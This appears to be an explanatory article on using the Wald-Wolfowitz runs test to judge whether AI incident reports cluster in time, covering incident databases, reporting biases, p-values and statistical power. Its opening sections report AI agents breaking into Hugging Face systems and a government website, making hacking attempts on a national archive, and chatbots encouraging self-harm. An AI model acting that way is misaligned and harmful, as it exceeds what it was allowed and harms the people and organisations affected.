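# The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test and the timing of AI incident reports

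## AI incident records and the question of clustering

The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test, named after the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, is a statistical test for sequences made of two symbols, such as heads and tails. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same symbol, and the test compares the number of runs in a sequence with the number expected if the order were random. A sequence with very few runs is clustered, meaning that identical symbols tend to appear next to each other. To apply the test to AI incidents, a researcher can record a 1 for each week in which a developer had at least one incident and a 0 for each week in which it had none.

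The news in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave people a reason to apply the runs test to AI incident reports. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and other developers soon disclosed cases of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Whether this is more clustering than chance would produce depends on what the public records contain and on how much clustering chance alone produces, which is more than most people expect.

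### Incidents, reports and their dates

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside what its operators allowed. A *report* is a published account of an incident. The Hugging Face break-in is one incident no matter how many newspapers covered it, so a count of reports mostly measures press interest.

Each incident has an *occurrence date*, the day it happened, and a *disclosure date*, the day it first became public. The two can be far apart. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI published six incidents on September 16, 2026, the earliest of which dated from October 2025. All six share a disclosure date, although their occurrence dates go back about eleven months. People who ask whether incidents cluster usually mean the occurrence dates, but they usually have only the disclosure dates.

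### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that human editors maintain from outside submissions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors work passively, sending in articles they read about incidents. The database then held 1,460 incidents. By September 19 the incident numbering had reached 1697, according to the page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

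Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. "Near harm" has a fairly strict meaning, which covers a robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Editors also presume that errors confined to testing don't qualify. So a model that ignores its instructions in a developer's training environment and hurts nobody may be an incident in the wider sense above and still have no entry in the database.

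The guide distinguishes reports from incidents, so a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same event goes into the existing entry. Editors date an incident by the day of the event if they can establish it, and otherwise by the day harm first occurred. If they can establish neither, they use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the source's publication. Some incident dates therefore record when an event was disclosed rather than when it happened.

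The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software compiles it. A news service groups articles into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident by actual harm, for instance to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights or property, and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to such harm. In the spring, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. One of the hazards from November 10 is a forecast of job losses in Germany over fifteen years, which does not belong in a calendar of incidents.

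The four-day window is a more serious problem for questions of timing. The monitor attaches articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to count as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards, so one incident can produce several entries, some dated long after it happened. For example, an entry dated November 10, 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June. The November news was that the prime minister had announced a regulator.

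The remaining source is developers' disclosures, which have no common format. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI now allows itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties. Its disclosures include details that no journalist could get, but the company decides which cases qualify.

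### What happens between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
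6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

Losses multiply across the filters, so if each one let through half of what reached it, one event in 64 would become an entry. The real losses can be far greater. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. They found twelve fully matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database, a few of which summarised many cases at once. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to the whole market, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Security incidents look similar. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them.

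Comparing developers requires knowing whose system was involved in each incident. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had made crude hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. The tactics resembled activity that Transluce had earlier traced to OpenAI, but the lab would not confidently attribute these attempts to the company, ABC News reports. An analyst has to decide whether to code those weeks as 1 for OpenAI, and the decision changes the sequence.

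A study of timing can still be valid when many incidents are missing. Suppose the six filters together let through one incident in fifty, with the same share every week and each incident passing independently of the others. The calendar becomes sparse and real clusters become harder to see, but incidents that occurred in random order stay in random order. Filters that let through a larger share of incidents at some times than at others can create false clusters. If journalists spend three weeks looking for AI stories after a scandal, more incidents get through in those weeks, and the calendar shows a cluster even though the incidents themselves were not clustered.

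Concentrations of entries can also partly reflect what editors happened to research, as Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup*. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Twelve consecutive entries, numbers 1513 to 1524, are all about Kosovo, because news of manipulated media around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Read in order of entry, they look like an outbreak, but the incidents date from August 2025 to May 2026.

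Even the incident dates may be imprecise. Three unrelated entries from the same batch (a network of YouTube videos about Alberta's secession, a fake video call impersonating a chief executive, and a stalking case in Pittsburgh) all carry the date May 1, 2025. The editors probably knew only the month, or only that something began around then. This does little harm in a monthly sequence, but in a weekly one the first week of each month would include incidents that belong in other weeks.

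### How much bunching chance produces

Even if the record were perfect, random events would still bunch. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of getting at least one run of four or more equal faces is about 77%. This can be calculated by marking each toss after the first with S if it matches the one before it and D if it doesn't. The result is a string of 19 letters, and all 524,288 possible strings are equally likely. A run of four equal faces appears as three S's in a row. Of the possible strings, 121,415, or about 23%, have no three S's in a row, and the rest contain the run.

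The probability that four particular tosses, say the fifth to the eighth, all show the same face is only one in eight. This is lower than the first figure because it applies to a place chosen beforehand, while the first covers a run anywhere in the sequence. It's easy to notice a cluster, calculate how unlikely it was for exactly those weeks, and forget that a cluster in any other weeks would have attracted just as much attention.

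If ten incidents occur at random times in a year, there is a 60% chance that at least two fall in the same week.

The classic example comes from the Second World War, when German flying bombs were falling on London and many people believed that the hits came in clusters. R. D. Clarke checked this in a short paper of 1946. Clarke took 144 square kilometres of south London, divided them into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each, 537 in all. If bombs fall independently and every square has the same chance of a hit, the expected number of squares with exactly *k* hits follows the Poisson formula,

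$$576 \cdot \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}, \qquad m = \frac{537}{576} \approx 0.932.$$

William Feller, who used the example in a textbook on probability, sets the two rows of figures side by side:

| Hits in a square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares counted | 229 | 211 | 93 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| Squares expected by chance | 226.74 | 211.39 | 98.54 | 30.62 | 7.14 | 1.57 |

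The hits show no sign of clustering, which would have left too many squares with no hits or a lot of hits, and too few in between. Feller comments that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster".

Clarke deliberately chose an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant. A wider area, with a heavily bombed middle and lightly bombed edges, could have shown an excess of empty and crowded squares even if every bomb fell independently. The choice is also hard to check because Clarke did not state exactly where the grid lay. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, had to work from clues when they tried to repeat the count. For AI incidents, the equivalent of Clarke's area would be a period in which the underlying rate held steady, and it isn't obvious that the AI industry has had one lately.

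### Null hypothesis and p-value

Clarke's comparison has the same logic as the runs test. Both start from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the analyst adopts to see how well the data fit it. Clarke's null hypothesis was that bombs fell on London independently and were equally likely to hit any square. For a sequence of incident weeks, the runs test takes the number of ones as given and assumes that every ordering of the ones and zeros is equally likely.

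The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For the London figures, a result is more extreme when the overall distance between the two rows of the table is larger. The chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of that distance, is 1.17. Bombs falling at random would produce a value at least that large about 88% of the time, so the p-value is 0.88 and the data give no reason to doubt that the bombs fell at random.

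Suppose a developer had incidents in three weeks out of six, all in a row. Three weeks with incidents and three without can be arranged in 20 orders, and in four of those the incident weeks form a single block. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 0.20, which is unremarkable. Now suppose four months out of twelve had incidents, again in a row. Only nine of the 495 possible orders have a single block, so the p-value drops to about 0.018. Many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis, though that threshold is a convention.

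A p-value of 0.018 means that, if chance alone were at work, a result at least this extreme would occur 1.8% of the time. It is not the probability that chance explains the result, which also depends on how common real clustering is. Suppose that incidents are really clustered at ten of 100 developers and that the test detects five of those ten. At the 0.05 threshold, it would also flag about 5% of the other 90, or four or five developers. Nearly half of the flagged developers would then be false positives, even though they all had p-values below 0.05.

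A high p-value is just as easy to overinterpret. It means the data are compatible with chance, but when the record covers a short period and few incidents, the data are also compatible with many other explanations.

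## How the runs test works

Suppose that a developer's monthly incident record for one year looks like this:

0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1

A run stops only where the symbol changes or where the sequence begins or ends, so a slash at each change makes the runs easy to see:

0 0 / 1 1 1 / 0 / 1 / 0 0 0 / 1 1

There are six runs, three of ones and three of zeros. The lone 1 in July is a run of length one. March and April are not a run on their own, because May has the same value.

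Runs of ones and runs of zeros alternate, so their numbers differ by at most one (Majumder, 1988, *The Distribution of the Longest Run Under Binomial Sampling*). If the total number of runs is even, there are equally many of each. If it is odd, the sequence starts and ends with the symbol that has the extra run.

The runs test uses only the total number of runs, *R*, and ignores their lengths. If the three incident runs above had lengths 2, 2 and 2 instead of 3, 1 and 2, the result would be the same.

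### Counting the orderings

Write $n_1$ for the number of ones, $n_0$ for the number of zeros and $N = n_1 + n_0$ for the length of the sequence. The orderings that the null hypothesis treats as equally likely differ only in which $n_1$ of the $N$ places hold the ones, so there are

$$\binom{N}{n_1} = \frac{N!}{n_1!\,n_0!}$$

of them.

Suppose every month has the same probability *p* of containing an incident, independently of the other months. A particular sequence then has probability $p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}$, which depends on how many ones it has but not on their order. If there are ten ones, every ordering is equally likely whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.6, so taking the number of ones as given means the analyst doesn't have to estimate *p*. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if reordering its elements doesn't change its probability. Independent months with a constant incident probability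 are the simplest example.

To find a p-value, the analyst has to know how many orderings have a given number of runs. Bradley (1960), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Tests*, counts them by imagining the ones in a line and widening some of the gaps between them to make room for zeros. Five ones, for instance, have four gaps. Widening two gaps breaks the ones into three runs, and there are six ways to pick the two. In general, breaking $n_1$ ones into *k* runs means picking $k-1$ of their $n_1 - 1$ gaps, and there are $\binom{n_1-1}{k-1}$ ways to do this. The same reasoning gives $\binom{n_0-1}{k-1}$ ways to break the $n_0$ zeros into *k* runs.

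It remains to fit the two sets of runs together. If there are *k* runs of each symbol, the total is $2k$. The sequence can start with a run of ones or a run of zeros, and that choice fixes the rest, which is where the factor of 2 comes from:

$$P(R=2k)=\frac{2\binom{n_1-1}{k-1}\binom{n_0-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{n_1}}$$

An odd total of $2k+1$ means that one symbol has $k+1$ runs and the other has *k*. The symbol with more runs has to come first, so there is no longer a choice of how to start. But either symbol could be the one with more runs, and the formula adds the two cases:

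$$P(R=2k+1)=\frac{\binom{n_1-1}{k}\binom{n_0-1}{k-1}+\binom{n_1-1}{k-1}\binom{n_0-1}{k}}{\binom{N}{n_1}}$$

Three ones and three zeros have only 20 orderings, so the formulas can be checked by hand. In an ordering with four runs, the ones form two runs (1 and 11, or 11 and 1), the zeros do the same, and either symbol can come first, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings. The formulas give 2, 4, 8, 4 and 2 orderings with two, three, four, five and six runs, and these add up to 20.

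### The mean and the variance

A new run begins wherever the symbol changes, so the number of runs is one more than the number of changes. *Runs tests*, by Ley and Paindaveine, uses this form of the statistic, which makes the mean easy to find.

Take any two neighbouring months. The earlier one is a 1 with probability $n_1/N$, and given that, the later one is a 0 with probability $n_0/(N-1)$. A zero followed by a one has the same probability, so the probability of a change is $2n_1n_0/(N(N-1))$. There are $N-1$ pairs of neighbours. Averages add up even when events depend on each other, so the mean number of runs is

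$$E(R) = 1 + \frac{2n_1n_0}{N}$$

Three ones and three zeros have a mean of 1 + 18/6 = 4, in agreement with the count above.

The variance takes more work, because changes at different places do depend on each other. It requires the average of the squared number of changes, which is a sum, over all ordered pairs of boundaries between months, of the probability that both boundaries are changes. There are three kinds of pairs:

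- A boundary paired with itself contributes the probability of a single change.
- Two boundaries next to each other share a month. Both are changes only if the three months read 101 or 010, which has probability $n_1n_0/(N(N-1))$.
- Two boundaries further apart involve four different months, and both are changes with probability $4n_1(n_1-1)n_0(n_0-1)/(N(N-1)(N-2)(N-3))$.

Adding all of this up and subtracting the square of the mean number of changes gives

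$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{2n_1n_0\,(2n_1n_0-N)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of runs typically falls from its mean.

When a sequence is long and contains reasonable numbers of both symbols, *R* approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with this mean and variance. An analyst can subtract the mean from the observed number of runs, divide by the standard deviation and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

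### Few runs and many runs

A number of runs well below the mean indicates clustering, and a number well above it indicates alternation, where a 1 tends to come next to a 0. Bradley mentions an example of each. Researchers have applied the test to wet and dry days, where wet weather that lasts several days would produce few runs. They have also applied it to the seats at a lunch counter, to see whether customers leave empty seats between themselves and the next person, which would produce many runs.

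People who try to imitate randomness tend to alternate too much. Ley and Paindaveine describe a classroom experiment by T. Varga in which some children toss a coin 200 times and write down the results, while others make up a sequence of 200 heads and tails. The teacher then tries to tell which is which, and a good strategy is to look for a run of five or more. More than 95% of real sequences contain one, but children who invent a sequence are usually afraid to write down long runs, so their sequences tend to have too many runs.

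Clustering produces fewer runs than expected by chance, so the test for it is one-sided, and the p-value is the probability of getting the observed number of runs or fewer if the order is random. A two-sided test checks for either too few or too many runs, usually by doubling the one-sided p-value. An analyst has to choose between the two tests before seeing the data, because someone who picks the side after seeing the result is in effect running a two-sided test and reporting half its p-value.

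### An example with 24 months

Suppose a developer had incidents in 10 months out of 24, in this order:

0 0 0 / 1 1 / 0 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 0

The sequence has seven runs. With $n_1 = 10$ and $n_0 = 14$, the mean number of runs across all orderings is 1 + 280/24 = 12.67, so this sequence has 5.67 fewer runs than average. The variance is 280 × 256 / (576 × 23) = 5.41, so the standard deviation is 2.33.

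For the exact p-value, the analyst counts the orderings with seven runs or fewer. For exactly seven, *k* is 3 in the odd formula:

$$\binom{9}{3}\binom{13}{2}+\binom{9}{2}\binom{13}{3} = 84 \times 78 + 36 \times 286 = 16{,}848$$

The other rows of the table come from the same two formulas. There are 1,961,256 orderings altogether.

| Runs | Orderings with exactly this many | Orderings with this many or fewer | Probability of this many or fewer |
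|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 234 | 258 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1,170 | 1,428 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | 5,616 | 7,044 | 0.0036 |
| 7 | 16,848 | 23,892 | 0.0122 |
| 8 | 48,048 | 71,940 | 0.0367 |
| 9 | 96,096 | 168,036 | 0.0857 |

The p-value is 23,892/1,961,256, or about 0.012. If every ordering were equally likely, about one sequence in 82 would have this few runs. At the conventional 0.05 threshold, up to eight runs would count as evidence of clustering.

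The normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.007, because seven runs is 5.67, or 2.44 standard deviations, below the mean. This is almost half below the exact value. The number of runs must be a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous, so the approximation improves if 7 is treated as the range from 6.5 to 7.5. The analyst therefore measures from 7.5 instead of 7, which is called the continuity correction. This reduces the distance to 2.22 standard deviations and raises the probability to 0.013, close to the exact value.

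Approximations mattered more when people did these calculations by hand. Frieda Swed and Churchill Eisenhart published tables of the exact distribution in 1943, for up to 20 symbols of each kind, and Bradley recommends the normal approximation for samples too large for the tables. The statistics program Survo computes the exact distribution for sequences of up to 1,000 symbols and uses the normal approximation for longer ones. Monthly or weekly incident records are much shorter than that, so there's little reason to approximate.

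### Short and sparse sequences

If a record is very short, even perfect clustering may not produce a low p-value. A record of three ones and three zeros has at least two runs, and two of its 20 possible orderings have exactly two (111000 and 000111). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so a test at the 0.05 threshold could never detect clustering in such a record.

In longer records the p-value can be small, but it moves in jumps because there are only a few possible numbers of runs. *Combining the run and Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon tests* (Dudley, 2005) gives an example with six symbols of each kind, where the probability of three runs or fewer is 0.0130 and the probability of four or fewer is 0.0671. An analyst who requires a p-value below 0.05 can therefore reject randomness only when there are three runs or fewer, which gives a false positive rate of 1.3% instead of 5%.

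When the number of runs in a two-sample comparison is borderline, Dudley suggests adding a test based on ranks. Applied to a calendar, that test would measure whether incidents come early or late in the record, not whether they come close together.

Sparse records have another peculiarity. Suppose that only two months out of 24 had incidents. The number of runs depends on where the two months are:

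| Position of the two incident months | Runs | Orderings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to each other, at the start or end of the record | 2 | 2 | 0.007 |
| Next to each other, anywhere else | 3 | 21 | 0.087 |
| One in the first month, one in the last | 3 | 1 | 0.087 |
| Apart, with exactly one of them at an end | 4 | 42 | 0.239 |
| Apart, with neither at an end | 5 | 210 | 1 |

The runs test gives the same p-value for two incidents in neighbouring months away from either end of the record as for two incidents 23 months apart, because both sequences change symbol twice. Moving the neighbouring pair from months 2 and 3 to months 1 and 2 lowers the p-value from 0.087 to 0.007, although the incidents are no closer together. The result therefore depends on where the record begins, which is often just when somebody happened to start collecting data.

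The normal approximation is inaccurate in this case too. For three runs, it gives about 0.037 even with the continuity correction, which is below the 0.05 threshold, but the exact value is 0.087.

One way around the problem at the ends is to count only the runs of ones. Bradley gives the distribution. To have *r* runs of ones, break the ones into *r* pieces and place them in *r* of the $n_0+1$ positions before, between and after the zeros:

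$$P(r \text{ runs of ones}) = \frac{\binom{n_1-1}{r-1}\binom{n_0+1}{r}}{\binom{N}{n_1}}$$

The two single-block examples in the discussion of p-values above used this count, so three incident weeks in a row out of six had a p-value of 0.20 wherever the block was. With the total number of runs, the p-value is 0.1 if the block is at one end and 0.3 if it's in the middle. For two incident months out of 24, counting only the incident runs now gives every neighbouring pair a p-value of 23/276, or 0.083, and the pair at opposite ends a p-value of 1.

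But the two statistics can also disagree in longer records. The 24-month sequence above has three runs of ones, which gives a p-value of 0.009, slightly below the total's 0.012. Another 24-month sequence with ten incident months and seven runs, but with incidents in both the first and last months, would have four runs of ones and a p-value of 0.067. An analyst who tried both statistics and reported the lower p-value would find clustering too often. The Wald-Wolfowitz test uses the total, as do the calculations that follow.

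### Rainfall, roulette and two samples

The hydrologist Robert E. Horton used runs to study rainfall in 1923, before the test had its present form. He looked at long records, including one of 176 years from Padua in Italy, and saw that wet years and dry years tended to come in groups. To measure this, he divided the number of years by twice the number of groups. When wet and dry years are equally likely and independent, a group lasts about two years on average, so the result should be close to 1. A much larger value suggests grouping. The 24-month example above would score 24/14, or 1.7. Horton meant the measure as a quick check before a laborious search for cycles, since groups of wet years can easily be mistaken for a cycle.

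Mathematicians had long been interested in runs, partly because of gambling. Majumder's history begins with Karl Pearson, who examined roulette results from Monte Carlo in 1897 and remarked that "the theory of runs is a very simple one", but presented none. Grünbaum derived the mean number of runs of a given length in 1904, and von Bortkiewicz derived the mean and variance of the number of runs in 1917. Both worked with symbols that have fixed probabilities, as on a roulette wheel, so the number of each symbol was random. Wishart and Hirschfeld found the full distribution of the total number of runs for that case in 1936.

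A few years later, Stevens's *Distribution of Groups in a Sequence of Alternatives* (1939) presented the distribution for fixed numbers of ones and zeros. Wald and Wolfowitz's *On a Test Whether Two Samples are from the Same Population* (1940) presented the same distribution and proved that it approaches a normal distribution. In December 1940, Mood's *The Distribution Theory of Runs* extended the theory to runs of particular lengths and to sequences with more than two kinds of symbols.

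As their title indicates, Wald and Wolfowitz wanted to know whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same population, not whether events cluster in time. They put all the measurements together, sort them by size, and replace each one with a label for the sample it came from. If the populations are the same, the labels should be well mixed. If one population has larger or more spread-out values, measurements from the same sample will tend to sit together and there will be few runs.

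Bradley works through an example with two treatments. The results for treatment *x* are 5, 14, 23, 61, 114, 125 and 131, and those for treatment *y* are 47, 55, 64, 66 and 71. In order of size, the labels are

x x x / y y / x / y y y / x x x

and there are five runs. Seven labels of one kind and five of the other have 792 orderings, of which 156 have five runs or fewer, so the p-value is about 0.20. The test finds no evidence of a difference between the treatments, although the *x* values are visibly more spread out.

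The calculation requires every ordering of the labels to be equally likely. Pitman explains in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* why this is true when both samples come from one population. Drawing a sample of seven and a sample of five gives the same probabilities as drawing twelve values at once and dividing them at random into seven and five. The random division does not depend on the values, so every ordering of the labels is equally likely.

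The test also works on a single sequence. Each month gets a 1 if it had an incident and a 0 if it didn't, and the labels are ordered by date instead of by size. The formulas don't change, because they involve only the orderings of two symbols. The calendar can still be treated as two samples, the dates of the months with incidents and the dates of the months without. The test then checks whether this split looks like a random division of a single set of dates.

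The reason for believing the null hypothesis is different for a calendar than for an experiment. In an experiment, researchers can make all orderings equally likely by drawing samples or assigning treatments at random. Nobody assigns incidents to months at random, so for a calendar the equal likelihood of all orderings is an assumption about how incidents arise and how they get into the record. A low p-value is evidence against that assumption as a whole, whether it fails because one incident led to another or because the incident months came later than the others, when the developer's systems were in wider use.

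Pitman compares tests that reshuffle labels to a criminal investigation in which the statistician is the first suspect. The charge, or null hypothesis, is that the labels are irrelevant and nothing important happened. A low p-value is evidence against this and suggests one or more other causes, but the test doesn't identify which.

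## What the test can detect and how many periods it needs

The null hypothesis of the runs test is that the incident sequence is exchangeable. Formally, for every row of ones and zeros $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and every reordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $N$,

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_N=x_N)=P(X_1=x_{\pi(1)},\dots,X_N=x_{\pi(N)})$$

A sequence can satisfy this even if its periods are not independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with an incident probability of 0.1 every month, or careless, with a probability of 0.6. An incident in January makes carelessness more likely, which raises the analyst's probability of an incident in February from 0.35 to 0.53, so the months are dependent. But whichever kind of developer it is, its incident probability stays the same all year, so incidents are no more likely to fall in neighbouring months than they would be in a random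 ordering. The runs test therefore rightly has no tendency to reject in this case.

The number of runs alone can't distinguish dependence between periods from a changing incident probability, because both can reduce it by about the same amount. Suppose months are independent, but the incident probability is 0.2 throughout the first year and 0.8 throughout the second. The 24-month sequence then has 8.7 runs on average, compared with 12.5 if the probability is 0.5 in every month. The average is also about 8.8 if incident and quiet months are equally likely overall, but each month has a 0.66 chance of being the same type as the month before.

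### The Markov alternative

The test is best at detecting a pattern in which each period depends only on the one before it, called a two-state Markov chain. In this chain, an incident has probability *a* in a period that follows an incident period and probability *b* in a period that follows a quiet one. The periods are independent if *a* equals *b*, and incident periods tend to cluster if *a* is larger.

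Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, give the probability of a whole sequence under this model. In the notation used above, with *v* runs of ones and *u* runs of zeros, it is

$$\frac{1}{b+1-a}\;b^{v}\,a^{\,n_1-v}\,(1-a)^{u}\,(1-b)^{\,n_0-u}$$

Once the numbers of ones and zeros are fixed, the probability of a sequence depends only on *u* and *v*. An extra run of ones replaces a factor *a* with the smaller factor *b*, and an extra run of zeros replaces $1-b$ with the smaller $1-a$, so every additional run makes the sequence less probable. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, each additional run multiplies the probability by two-thirds, so a particular ordering with seven runs is about 11 times as probable as one with 13.

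A test has the most power when it rejects the null hypothesis for the sequences that are most probable under the alternative relative to the null. All orderings are equally likely under the null, and those with the fewest runs are most probable under the alternative, so these are the sequences to reject, as the runs test does. Lehmann and Romano conclude that no test has more power against this alternative among tests whose false positive rate is the same for every underlying incident probability. The values of *a* and *b* affect only the choice among borderline sequences when the false positive rate must be exactly 5%.

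David (1947), in *A Power Function for Tests of Randomness in a Sequence of Alternatives*, derived a formula for the test's power against Markov chains and plotted it for a few typical sequences. Bateman (1948), in *On the Power Function of the Longest Run as a Test*, compared the number of runs and the length of the longest run as tests of independence in sequences of 10 to 20 symbols. The number of runs appeared to be uniformly better.

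The runs test's advantage is limited to some kinds of departure from randomness. When a small share of a set of measurements comes from a shifted distribution, a runs test on their signs is much weaker than several standard alternatives, according to *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013).

### Calculating the power

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Power is easy to calculate if ones and zeros are equally common on average and each period repeats the previous period's symbol with the same probability *s*. The number of runs is one plus the number of changes, and 24 months have 23 boundaries where a change can occur. A change occurs at each boundary with probability $1-s$, independently of the others, so the number of changes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads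 in 23 tosses of a coin.

For a random sequence, the coin is fair. Seven or fewer heads then come up 4.7% of the time, and eight or fewer 10.5% of the time. A one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold can therefore reject only if there are at most seven changes, or eight runs. If *s* is 0.6, the probability of a result that low is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{7}\binom{23}{c}\,0.4^{c}\,0.6^{\,23-c}\approx 0.237$$

So the test would miss clustering of this strength about three times out of four. The same calculation for longer records and stronger clustering gives these figures:

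| Periods | Reject at this many runs or fewer | False positive rate | Power if *s* = 0.6 | Power if *s* = 0.7 | Power if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 4.7% | 24% | 62% | 93% |
| 60 | 23 | 3.4% | 39% | 91% | over 99% |
| 120 | 51 | 4.9% | 71% | over 99% | over 99% |

In a long sequence, runs last 2.5 periods on average if *s* is 0.6 and 5 if it is 0.8, compared with 2 if the order is random.

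The table slightly overstates the power of the exact test described earlier. It uses the same cutoff for any number of ones, while the exact test sets a separate cutoff for each number and keeps the false positive rate below 5% in every case. With 24 periods and *s* = 0.6, the power of the exact test is only about 18%.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, derive a formula for the number of periods needed. It applies to a test that compares how often a one follows a one with how often a one follows a zero, which in long sequences is equivalent to the best test against a Markov chain. At the 0.05 threshold, a power of 80% requires about

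$$\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{2s-1}\right)^2$$

periods. The two numbers on top are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% false positive rate and the 80% power. For *s* = 0.6 the formula gives about 155 periods, which is almost 13 years of monthly data or three years of weekly data. For *s* = 0.7 it gives 39. Switching from months to weeks doesn't necessarily help, though. The weekly sequence has more periods but a smaller share of ones, and a tendency that is strong from one month to the next may be weak from one week to the next.

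Clustering is even harder to detect in records with few incidents. If four of 24 months had incidents, the p-value is below 0.05 only with four or fewer runs. Two separate pairs of consecutive incident months, neither at an end of the record, make five runs, which gives a p-value of 0.067.

### What a non-significant result is worth

Suppose that two years of monthly data give a p-value above 0.05. This happens with about 95% of random sequences, but also with 76% of sequences in which *s* is 0.6. If an analyst thought beforehand that these two possibilities were equally likely, the result should raise the probability of randomness only from 50% to 56%. The result is much better evidence against strong clustering. Only 7% of sequences with *s* = 0.8 give a p-value above 0.05, so if the two equally likely possibilities were randomness and *s* = 0.8, the probability of randomness should rise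 from 50% to 93%.

Two years of monthly data can show that a developer is unlikely to have incident spells and quiet spells of about five months each, but they provide very little evidence about whether incidents have a mild tendency to cluster.

Harang and Kott (2017), in *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process*, used the Kolmogorov test to check whether reports of malicious software on five organisations' networks arrived independently at a constant rate. The test measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and an expected one. On the three networks with the most reports (168, 718 and 916), every p-value was below 0.001. The other two had 51 and 77 reports, and their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.22. Harang and Kott point out that there may have been too little data to reject randomness on these two networks, especially the one with 51 reports.

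### Clusters the test misses

The runs test replaces the number of incidents in each period with a 1 or a 0 and then compares only neighbouring periods. Other statistics, such as the *variance-to-mean ratio* of the incident counts, use the information this leaves out. The ratio measures whether incidents cluster within periods. It's about 1 if incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, and higher if some periods have many incidents while most have none. It doesn't depend on the order of the periods.

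The *scan statistic* is the largest number of incidents in any window of a fixed length, and it can show whether one stretch of the record was unusually busy. The analyst has to choose the length of the window before seeing the data.

The three calendars below each have six incidents in 24 months. The p-values for the variance-to-mean ratio and the scan statistic assume that each incident is equally likely to fall in any month, independently of the others.

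| Incidents | Runs | p-value, runs test | Variance-to-mean ratio | p-value, ratio | p-value, scan with eight-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in month 7, three in month 18 | 5 | 1 | 2.87 | 0.001 | above 0.87 |
| One in each of months 10 to 15 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One in each of months 9, 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16 | 7 | 0.089 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.013 |

The first calendar has two bursts of three incidents, but the runs test counts them as two isolated incident months. In the second calendar, the incident months form a single block, the pattern the runs test detects best, but no month has more than one incident, so the variance-to-mean ratio gives no sign of clustering.

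The third calendar is almost as concentrated as the second, with all six incidents in eight months. But two quiet months, 11 and 14, split the block into three. Each gap adds two runs, and together they raise the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.089. The scan statistic doesn't change because the incidents still fit in one window. A single unreported incident could easily leave a gap like these in a real record.

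If a developer has so many incidents that every month has at least one, the sequence is all ones and has only one possible ordering, so the p-value is 1 even if the monthly total varies between one and fifty. No other test on the same sequence would do better. For this reason, *Testing exchangeability* (2021), which develops a different test for binary sequences, has to exclude Markov chains that can get stuck in one state. Shorter periods or the counts themselves would be more informative.

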